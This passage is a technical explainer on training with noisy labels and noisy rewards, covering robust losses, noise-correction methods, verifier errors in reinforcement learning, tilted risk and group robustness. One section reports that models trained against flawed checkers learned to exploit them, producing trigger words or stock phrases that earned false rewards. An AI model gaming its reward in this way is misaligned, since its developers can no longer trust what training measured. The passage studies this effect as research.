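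This is because the proof concerns expected loss, as if the data were unlimited. For a finite sample, Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on noisy labels adds at most ε/[1 − eK/(K − 1)] to the error rate, where ε shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the model. With ten classes, this limit is three times ε at 60% noise and nine times ε at 80%. For a network flexible enough to fit random labels, ε is too large for the guarantee to be useful, since such a network can reduce even the absolute error on wrong labels to zero. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, cross-entropy would also classify correctly under uniform noise, because the model would learn the probabilities of the noisy labels and the true class would still be the most probable. For large networks, then, the benefit of a robust loss must come mainly from what happens during training.

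### Errors that follow a pattern

Label noise can depend on the class, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. For this noise, the proof needs two further conditions besides an upper limit on the loss, which absolute error satisfies. Examples of each class must receive the correct label more often than any one wrong label, and the best classifier must have zero risk on clean data, which means that no input can be ambiguous.

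When an input is ambiguous, wrong labels can change the best answer even if most examples of each class are labeled correctly. Suppose that 60% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats and 40% show dogs, and that annotators label 40% of the cats as dogs but never label dogs as cats. Then 64% of the photographs are labeled "dog" (the 40% that show dogs and another 24% that show cats), so "dog" is the best prediction of the label, even though the photograph is more likely to show a cat.

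Ghosh and colleagues also consider noise in which each example has its own error rate e(x), with errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes. With K classes, each example's clean loss is then weighted by 1 − e(x)K/(K − 1). In a ten-class problem, an image that annotators get wrong 60% of the time counts a third as much as one they always get right. This does no harm if the model can fit every input perfectly. Otherwise, training gives up accuracy on the images that annotators find difficult, which are likely to include rare cases. If the lowest possible clean risk is ρ and no error rate exceeds 60%, the classifier learned from noisy data can have a clean risk of up to 3ρ. The theorems don't cover errors that depend on the image and also favour a particular wrong class, as people's errors usually do.

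### Why robust losses underfit

Apart from a constant factor of 2, absolute error multiplies the cross-entropy pull of 1 − p by p, so a label that the network finds implausible has almost no pull. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At p = 0.9, the factor is 0.93 for q = 0.7 and 0.9 for q = 1, so well-fitted examples affect training almost as much as they would under cross-entropy. At p = 0.01, the factor is 0.04 for q = 0.7 and 0.01 for q = 1.

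The factor depends only on p, so the ambulance and the mislabelled van in the driving example, both at p = 0.02, each lose 94% of their influence on training at q = 0.7. Sanyal and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks trained to withstand small worst-case changes to their inputs. The networks failed to fit some mislabelled images, but also some atypical images with correct labels. Failing to fit the atypical images accounts for part of the networks' lower test accuracy, because test sets contain similar images.

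Early in training, the network gives nearly every example's label a low probability. With 100 classes, that probability starts at about 0.01, so under absolute error each example changes the network only about a hundredth as much as under cross-entropy. Larger steps could make up for that, but an example whose label has a probability of 0.02 would still have twice the effect of one at 0.01, which favours the examples the network already fits better. On clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu found that absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven.

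Generalised cross-entropy avoids most of this difficulty. Zhang and Sabuncu compared it, with q = 0.7, against cross-entropy and absolute error under 40% uniform label noise. They evaluated each network after the training pass that gave its highest accuracy on noisy held-out labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.1% with generalised cross-entropy, 81.9% with cross-entropy and 67.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-100, it was 61.8%, 48.2% and 9.0% respectively.

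### Adding a faster loss to a robust one

Active-passive losses are another compromise. They are a weighted sum,

L = α · L(active) + β · L(passive)

where the active term raises the probability of the recorded class and the passive term also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes. A typical active term is normalised cross-entropy, which divides cross-entropy by its total over all K labels and so makes it symmetric. Absolute error often serves as the passive term.

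The right weights depend on the noise rate, which developers seldom know, so they usually find the weights by trial and error on each dataset. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) showed that badly chosen weights substantially reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise. Even recommended weights can be unreliable. On CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, normalised cross-entropy plus absolute error averaged 15.2% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points.

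Kurucu and colleagues propose a loss function with one setting, which training adjusts along with the network's parameters. Training moved the loss towards absolute error at high noise rates and towards cross-entropy on clean data. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, this loss scored 59.2%, against 40.7% for cross-entropy. With 40% class-dependent noise, its advantage was only 1.7 points. Without noise, it scored 70.6%, against 72.9% for cross-entropy. Training took 1.37 times as long.

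### Correcting for a known pattern of errors

If the pattern of errors is known, one can build it into the loss. Let T be a matrix whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to use T.

Forward correction converts the network's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the recorded label. Suppose that annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but never the reverse, and the network assigns an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The probability that the recorded label is "dog" is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 0.46. If the label is "dog", the loss is 0.78 instead of the 2.3 it would be without correction, because a "dog" label is weak evidence against a cat.

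Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. With two classes, A and B, and 20% of labels flipped in each direction, the corrected loss for the label A is 1.33 · L(A) − 0.33 · L(B). For an example whose true class is A, the expected corrected loss is exactly L(A). However, the correction increases variance. At a flip rate of 45%, the weights become 5.5 and −4.5, so the average is still right, but getting close to it takes a much larger sample.

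Both corrections depend on an accurate T. Zhang and Sabuncu tested forward correction on CIFAR-100 with noise that moved labels from each class to the next. With the true matrix, accuracy fell only 0.3 points, from 71.1% at 10% noise to 70.8% at 40%. With an estimated matrix, it was 34.4% at 40% noise, worse than the 42.7% from cross-entropy without correction. On CIFAR-10, the estimated matrix raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, while the true matrix gave 88.1%. Estimation may have worked less well on CIFAR-100 partly because a matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries, compared with 100 for ten classes.

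Even correcting the loss with the true matrix does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if the network can fit each example separately, the corrected loss is still lowest when the network is certain of every recorded label. This may be why generalised cross-entropy reached 53.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, while forward correction with the true matrix reached 44.6%. *L_DMI* (2019) introduces a loss that needs no matrix and is provably robust to any pattern of class-dependent errors, but the proof does not cover errors that depend on the example.

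### Selecting and relabelling examples

Selection removes suspect examples from training. Zhang and Sabuncu did this by truncating their loss, making it constant when the network gives an example's label a probability of 0.5 or less, so that those examples don't change the network. On CIFAR-10, they started truncating only after 40 passes through the data, because an untrained network gives nearly every label a probability far below 0.5. They then reselected the examples every ten passes. With 40% class-dependent noise, truncation raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.3%.

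Dropping examples makes the most sense when none of the available labels is correct. In another test, Zhang and Sabuncu added CIFAR-100 images, randomly labeled with CIFAR-10 classes, to the training data. Accuracy was 79.6% with the truncated loss and 71.1% with the untruncated loss.

Relabelling replaces a suspect label with a better guess, often the network's own prediction. This keeps the image in the training set, but if the prediction is wrong, training then reinforces the mistake. Kurucu and colleagues note that many selection and relabelling methods need extra networks or assumptions about the noise, and often a clean validation set. Selection by loss or confidence also assumes that wrong labels look less plausible than correct ones. This assumption failed for the rare skin lesions that Co-teaching discarded.

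### The premium when the labels are correct

Anscombe tested a rule for outliers by how much worse it makes the results when all the data are good, and the same test applies to robust losses. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports the figures for CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. The last column is one of the paper's own losses, the balanced quadratic function.

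| Labels in CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Balanced quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 71.4% | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| Uniform, 20% | 57.0% | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| Uniform, 40% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
| Uniform, 80% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 60.3% |
| Example-dependent, 40% | 41.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Human annotators | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.8% |

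With no added label noise, generalised cross-entropy scores 6.9 points below cross-entropy. Kurucu and colleagues found a similar gap of 6.5 points, and a gap of 61.6 points for absolute error, which scored only 11.3%. In both studies generalised cross-entropy was more accurate than cross-entropy at 20% uniform noise, and a straight line between the results at 0% and 20% puts the two level at about 10%. With fewer wrong labels than that, cross-entropy would probably have been the better choice. There was no clear gap on CIFAR-10, where generalised cross-entropy scored 1.1 points below cross-entropy in one study and 1.2 above in the other. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how hard the task is as well as on the loss function.

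Hu and Ma's loss function appears to make a classifier more robust to wrong labels without reducing its accuracy, but that result needs independent confirmation. Kurucu and colleagues and Hu and Ma both tested normalised cross-entropy combined with reverse cross-entropy (a scaled form of absolute error) on CIFAR-100 at 40% uniform noise, using the same type of network. Kurucu and colleagues reported 36.5% accuracy, while Hu and Ma reported 58.1%. The difference of almost 22 points is larger than the differences between most of the robust losses in either study. For cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy, the two studies agree to within two points.

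### Late overfitting

Hu and Ma also tracked test accuracy during training for two established robust losses, generalised cross-entropy and a combination of normalised cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss. Accuracy rose quickly, but under several kinds of noise it later stalled or fell, which suggests that the networks were gradually memorising wrong labels despite the robust losses.

In a 2018 experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a shallow network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label noise and measured accuracy after 100 passes, long after overfitting had begun. Accuracy was 64.8% with generalised cross-entropy, only slightly above the 62.4% with cross-entropy, compared with 74.3% with absolute error and 79.1% with the truncated loss. Generalised cross-entropy delays memorisation but does not prevent it, so the choice of when to stop training still matters.

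Hu and Ma suspect that a network learns similar misleading features for images of one class that have different wrong labels, so fitting one wrong label also raises the probabilities of other wrong classes. Their loss therefore includes a term that compares the recorded class with each of the other classes. Fitting a wrong label then lowers the loss less if it also makes unrelated classes more probable.

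### Human errors

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the same images as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but with labels from human annotators. One way to compare human with synthetic noise is to find synthetic noise that lowers the accuracy of cross-entropy training by a similar amount. In Hu and Ma's tests, cross-entropy training reached 49.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100N and 50.4% under 30% class-dependent noise. Switching to generalised cross-entropy added 1.9 points with the human labels, 3.5 with the class-dependent noise and 17.5 with 40% uniform noise.

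Results were similar on the worst of the human label sets for CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy scored 61.8% and generalised cross-entropy 75.3%, a gain of 13.5 points. The gain was 24.2 points under 40% uniform noise and 22.0 under 40% synthetic example-dependent noise, although cross-entropy scored only slightly lower under either than it did with the human labels. Synthetic noise may therefore not be a good substitute for human error, even when it varies with the image.

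On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with naturally occurring label errors, the choice of loss made little difference. Cross-entropy scored 68.0%, generalised cross-entropy 69.1% and the better of Hu and Ma's two losses 70.0%. The differences were larger on WebVision, a set of images from the web, where the same three losses scored 65.5%, 69.9% and 72.2%.

The order in which networks learn probably explains much of the difference between human and uniform noise. Random errors have no pattern, so a network fits them late, and a robust loss or early stopping can prevent it from fitting most of them. If annotators regularly label a certain kind of cat as a dog, a network can learn that pattern as early as it learns the correct ones. Zhang and Sabuncu offered a similar explanation for the weak results of generalised cross-entropy under class-dependent noise. They had swapped labels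 between similar classes, and believed that the networks had become confident in the wrong labels.

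## Can language models learn from wrong rewards?

Like classifiers, language models that learn from rewards can tolerate many random errors in those rewards, although training takes longer and may end at a lower accuracy. Errors that keep rewarding the same wrong answer do more harm, and the corrections researchers have tested against them have not worked.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. In the most common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the push on answer i is proportional to its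 advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passing answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the question has no effect. Training usually also includes clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text, and a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

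A language model trained with rewards learns from its own answers, whereas a classifier's training examples are fixed in advance. The model therefore learns something false from a wrong entry in the answer key only if it sometimes gives that answer. But training can make the model produce more of the answers that the checker marks incorrectly.

### False rewards and missed rewards

Checkers make two kinds of mistake, rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted both in the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the answer key gave the same number as the fraction 448/15625. A language model acting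 as judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including an empty answer box where the correct answer was −50.

Let ρ₀ be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ₁ the share of right answers that do not. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the average reward is 1 − ρ₁ for right answers and ρ₀ for wrong ones. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

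With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so J is 0.7. When ρ₀ and ρ₁ are equal, J is the same multiplier that Ghosh and colleagues found for two-class classifiers.

### How much random error is too much

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. In their simplest case, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

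dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, the wrong answers take over. The threshold is therefore the point where the two error rates add up to 1. Below it, errors slow learning down but do not change where it ends. The formula also shows that a model that never answers a question correctly (p = 1) cannot learn to do so from rewards alone.

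Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5, but based on their formulas, the delay appears to be longer late in training. Without missed rewards, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any missed rewards it falls in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as long instead of about three times.

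Real training runs stop long before they reach such limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' coding model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were missed rewards and 14.6 when most were false rewards. The survey also describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

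The way errors are grouped matters as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored it by the share of tests passed. It scored 0.884 after training with clean rewards and 0.883 when they reversed the results for every answer to 10% of questions. When they instead reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, it scored 0.863, though that figure rests on only two runs. When they reversed results for whole questions, the average loss stayed within one point at rates up to 20%, but the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

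Plesner and colleagues explain that reversing the rewards for a whole group of answers does little harm because it only changes the sign of every advantage. At an error rate of 20%, the average advantage is therefore 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, times its error-free value. Reversing the reward for a single answer can create a signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. If the checker rejects all of them, the question has no effect on training, but if it rejects just one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and training makes it less probable even though it is right.

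### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, one can correct the rewards before using them. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues, like the backward correction for classifiers, inverts the errors. It replaces each observed reward r with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an observed reward of 1 is corrected to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an observed reward of 0 is corrected to −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A right answer receives the higher value 80% of the time and the lower value 20% of the time, which averages to 1. A wrong answer receives them 10% and 90% of the time, which averages to 0, so in both cases the corrected reward equals the true reward on average.

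This result assumes that both rates are known, that they add up to less than 1, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. As with classifiers, the correction also magnifies random variation.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction. If two of eight answers pass, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed number instead. By default they still subtract an average of the group's other rewards, which removes the shift by ρ₀. The correction then only multiplies the rewards by 1/J, here 1.43, which strengthens them relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So some of the benefit they measured may come from dropping GRPO's division rather than from knowing the error rates.

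Their forward correction needs only ρ₁. It weights rewarded answers by ρ₁ and unrewarded ones by ρ₁ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7, so training works by making wrong answers less probable.

With random errors at these rates, both corrections came close to the results of training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues also ran a harder test that violated their assumptions. Wrong answers earned a reward 20% of the time, and right answers failed to earn one 5% or 45% of the time, depending on their format. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement whenever J is positive, but the uncorrected model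 got worse even though J was at least 0.35 for every format.

Gains were smaller with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated the missed-reward rate by having a small language model recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. The forward correction then raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

### Wrong answers that were right

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was rewarded only for wrong answers. They built the answer key from the model's own wrong answers. Training on it raised accuracy on MATH-500 by as much as 24 points, to within 5 points of the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

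Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer written in a different form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong answers, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data this way, leaving 12,769 problems.

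They retrained the same model on what remained. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems. With a single attempt per question, the model still did better than before training, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. That suggests it had learned the expected format and little mathematics. With several attempts per question, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

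The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, including the forward correction with the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data, and none beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original examples still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower. Correcting the data by hand worked better than the algorithm here, but it was practical because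 there were only 600 examples.

### Why the corrections failed

Calculating J for a single question shows how these errors differ from random ones. Suppose the key contains one of the model's own wrong answers. A right answer never earns a reward, so ρ₁ is 1 and J is −ρ₀, which is negative if the model ever repeats its mistake. The model usually does repeat it, and Zhu and Kang found that average rewards during training were 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one.

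If half the questions have such keys, the average J over all questions can still be positive. A correction based on the average error rates treats every question the same, so it still reinforces the wrong answers on that half. Random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a question came up, so a right answer that was denied a reward once would probably get one the next time.

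Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile the two sides, and it mostly works. Claims of tolerance rest largely on tests that reversed rewards at random, and claims of damage on tests that rewarded wrong answers the model already tended to give. The format-dependent test by Cai and colleagues falls in between. Its reward errors followed a pattern, but right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format, so a correction could help.

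### Rewards from a coin toss

The distinction does not explain another of Shao and colleagues' results. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards use no answer key, so right answers hidden in the key cannot explain the gain. Zhu and Kang tested a key of random whole numbers, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Their experiment differs from random rewards because nearly every answer fails. A single chance match in a group of 16 then has an advantage of 3.87, which may be why the training was so harmful.

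Coin-toss rewards make J zero, so on average they should not favour any answer. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping introduces a bias that strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

Memorisation may also explain why random rewards can help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation*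 replies that the data used in its own training runs do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this does not show that the model had never seen the test problems. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

Memorised answers may not fully explain the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on random text instead of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then make more common. If so, a benchmark score can rise because the model uses abilities it already had, without learning anything from its rewards.

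### Errors that training can exploit

False rewards are most dangerous when they depend on something the model can easily produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that such systematic errors could slow training, stop it early or ruin the model. In Gupta and Joshi's simple arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Rewarding wrong answers with a trigger word only half the time did no such damage.

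The initial error rate is a poor guide to this risk. An error may be rare at first because the model seldom uses the trigger, but each false reward makes the model more likely to use it. In one study in the survey, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began with stock phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so almost all of this evidence comes from one family of models.

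### Noisy human preferences

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability p that people prefer answer A to answer B. The usual loss is cross-entropy, so if someone chooses A, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − p.

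A robust preference loss allows for some share of the recorded choices, say 10%, being reversed. One version uses the two-class backward correction, which multiplies the loss for the recorded choice by 1.125 (0.9/0.8) and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite choice. A more cautious version, a form of label smoothing, adds 0.9 times the loss for the recorded choice to 0.1 times the loss for the opposite one.

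Both versions make the model's confidence less accurate if no choices are actually reversed. The pull of the corrected loss is 1.125 − p, which is still 0.125 when p reaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the model becomes overconfident. The pull of the smoothed loss is 0.9 − p, which falls to zero when p reaches 0.9, so the model stays less certain than it should be about clear cases, though it still ranks the two answers correctly.

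Both versions assume that reversals are random, and that assumption matters here too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference learning in which errors depended on features of the options. In some settings these errors badly degraded a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit protection often did better.

Reversed choices are also hard to distinguish from real differences in taste. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, ordinary training settles at p = 0.7, while the corrected loss with an assumed error rate of 10% settles at (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.75. Assuming an error rate of 30% raises the result to 1, which amounts to treating all 30 people who preferred B as mistaken.

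## Should training ignore or emphasise the examples a model gets wrong?

Ignoring the examples a model gets wrong guards against errors in the data, while emphasising them helps with rare cases. A method that uses only the loss cannot do both. Methods that come closer to doing both use further information, such as an example's class, who labelled it, or a small set of trusted examples.

### One setting for two opposite aims

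Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put both aims into one formula. It replaces the average loss with

R(t) = (1/t) · log[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(t · ℓᵢ)]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t is the tilt, which the developer chooses. As t approaches zero, R(t) becomes the ordinary average. As t rises without limit it approaches the largest loss, and as t falls without limit it approaches the smallest.

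The gradient of R(t) is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights

wᵢ = exp(t · ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t · ℓⱼ)

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Ordinary training gives each a third of the weight. A tilt of −2 gives the third example about 1% of the weight, and a tilt of +2 gives it about 96%.

Li and colleagues prove that raising a positive tilt never lowers the average training loss and never raises the maximum. The proof covers generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression but not neural networks. The five waits at the clinic (9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 minutes) show both effects. Predicting the mean, 20 minutes, gives an average squared error of 400 and a maximum of 1,600. With a very large positive tilt, the best fit is 34.5 minutes, halfway between the shortest and longest waits. The maximum squared error falls to 650, but the average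 rises to 611, and the fit is now more than 23 minutes away from every patient's wait. No single number fits both the short waits and the long one, but a model given information about why one patient waited an hour might fit that wait without getting the others wrong.

To test a negative tilt, Li and colleagues predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training answers with random numbers. With 40% of the answers replaced, the root mean squared error on clean test data was 2.83 for ordinary training, 1.78 for Huber's loss and 1.10 for the tilted loss with t = −2. Training without the corrupted examples gave 1.07. With 80% replaced, the error was 4.74 for both ordinary training and Huber's loss, and 1.68 for the tilted loss. Huber's loss does worse because an outlier's influence on training stays constant as its error grows, while a negative tilt reduces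 that influence almost to zero.

Random numbers give a model no pattern to fit, but structured errors can. In a small synthetic example where 80% of the points had structured errors, the tilted loss could fit those errors instead of the good data.

A negative tilt also distorts the loss when the data are clean. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with unlimited data the tilted loss is lower than the true expected loss. If the mean of the squared loss has a finite upper bound, the gap is at most |t| times that bound. The paper's best guaranteed rate of improvement in that case requires shrinking the tilt towards zero in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Li and colleagues used a tilt of −2 in all their experiments with negative tilt, and it worked well there, but the theory gives no reason to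 expect one value to suit every dataset.

### Why a single odd example may be worth fitting

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorise odd examples to be as accurate as possible. He treats each class as a mixture of many small subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear only once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all future cases, fitting its one example improves accuracy by about 1/n. If it is much rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these two kinds of subpopulation, so a model that avoids memorising the useless examples will also miss some that would have improved its accuracy.

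Feldman proves that the expected error of any learning method is at least

best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the unknown frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over the frequencies considered plausible in advance. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is 0.47/n. Getting all of these examples wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. A model that guesses among ten classes would get a tenth of them right, so it would add about 7 points to the best possible error of about 15%.

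The argument extends to data with some wrong labels. A single example is still worth fitting if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, although the gain shrinks as that margin narrows. But when a wrong label appears among many similar examples, the model can infer the right answer from the others, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They defined the memorisation of an example as the probability that a network predicts its label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. They estimated this by training 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and 4,000 on samples of CIFAR-100. About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage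 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

In CIFAR-100 they also found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably improved predictions on one test image. Training without those memorised images lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The second drop is large partly because they chose these test images for being sensitive to the removed images, but the same 888 images account for nearly all of the overall drop. Some of the benefit is an artefact of data collection, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. However, more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker link, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

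*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets, and that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

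This is a stronger reason to avoid suppressing rare examples than to give them extra weight. Large networks usually fit every training example even without extra weight, so ordinary training already provides the benefit Feldman describes. The reason to add weight is that a model can still perform badly on new examples from some groups after fitting their training examples.

### Training for the worst group

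Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives badly fitted examples extra weight because it trains for the worst case over a set of distributions. One version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted share α of the training examples. With 100 examples and α = 20%, it trains on the 20 with the highest losses. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) explains how this protects groups that nobody has identified. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, no group can have a higher average loss than the worst-fitted share α. Lowering the average loss on that share therefore limits the average loss of every group.

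But the worst-fitted examples may have nothing in common, and training this way may optimise the model for distributions that never occur. For this reason Sagawa and colleagues use group DRO, which considers only mixtures of known groups. The mixture with the highest loss consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the largest group loss. The table compares average and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, the CelebA hair-colour task and MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

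| Task and settings | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
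| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

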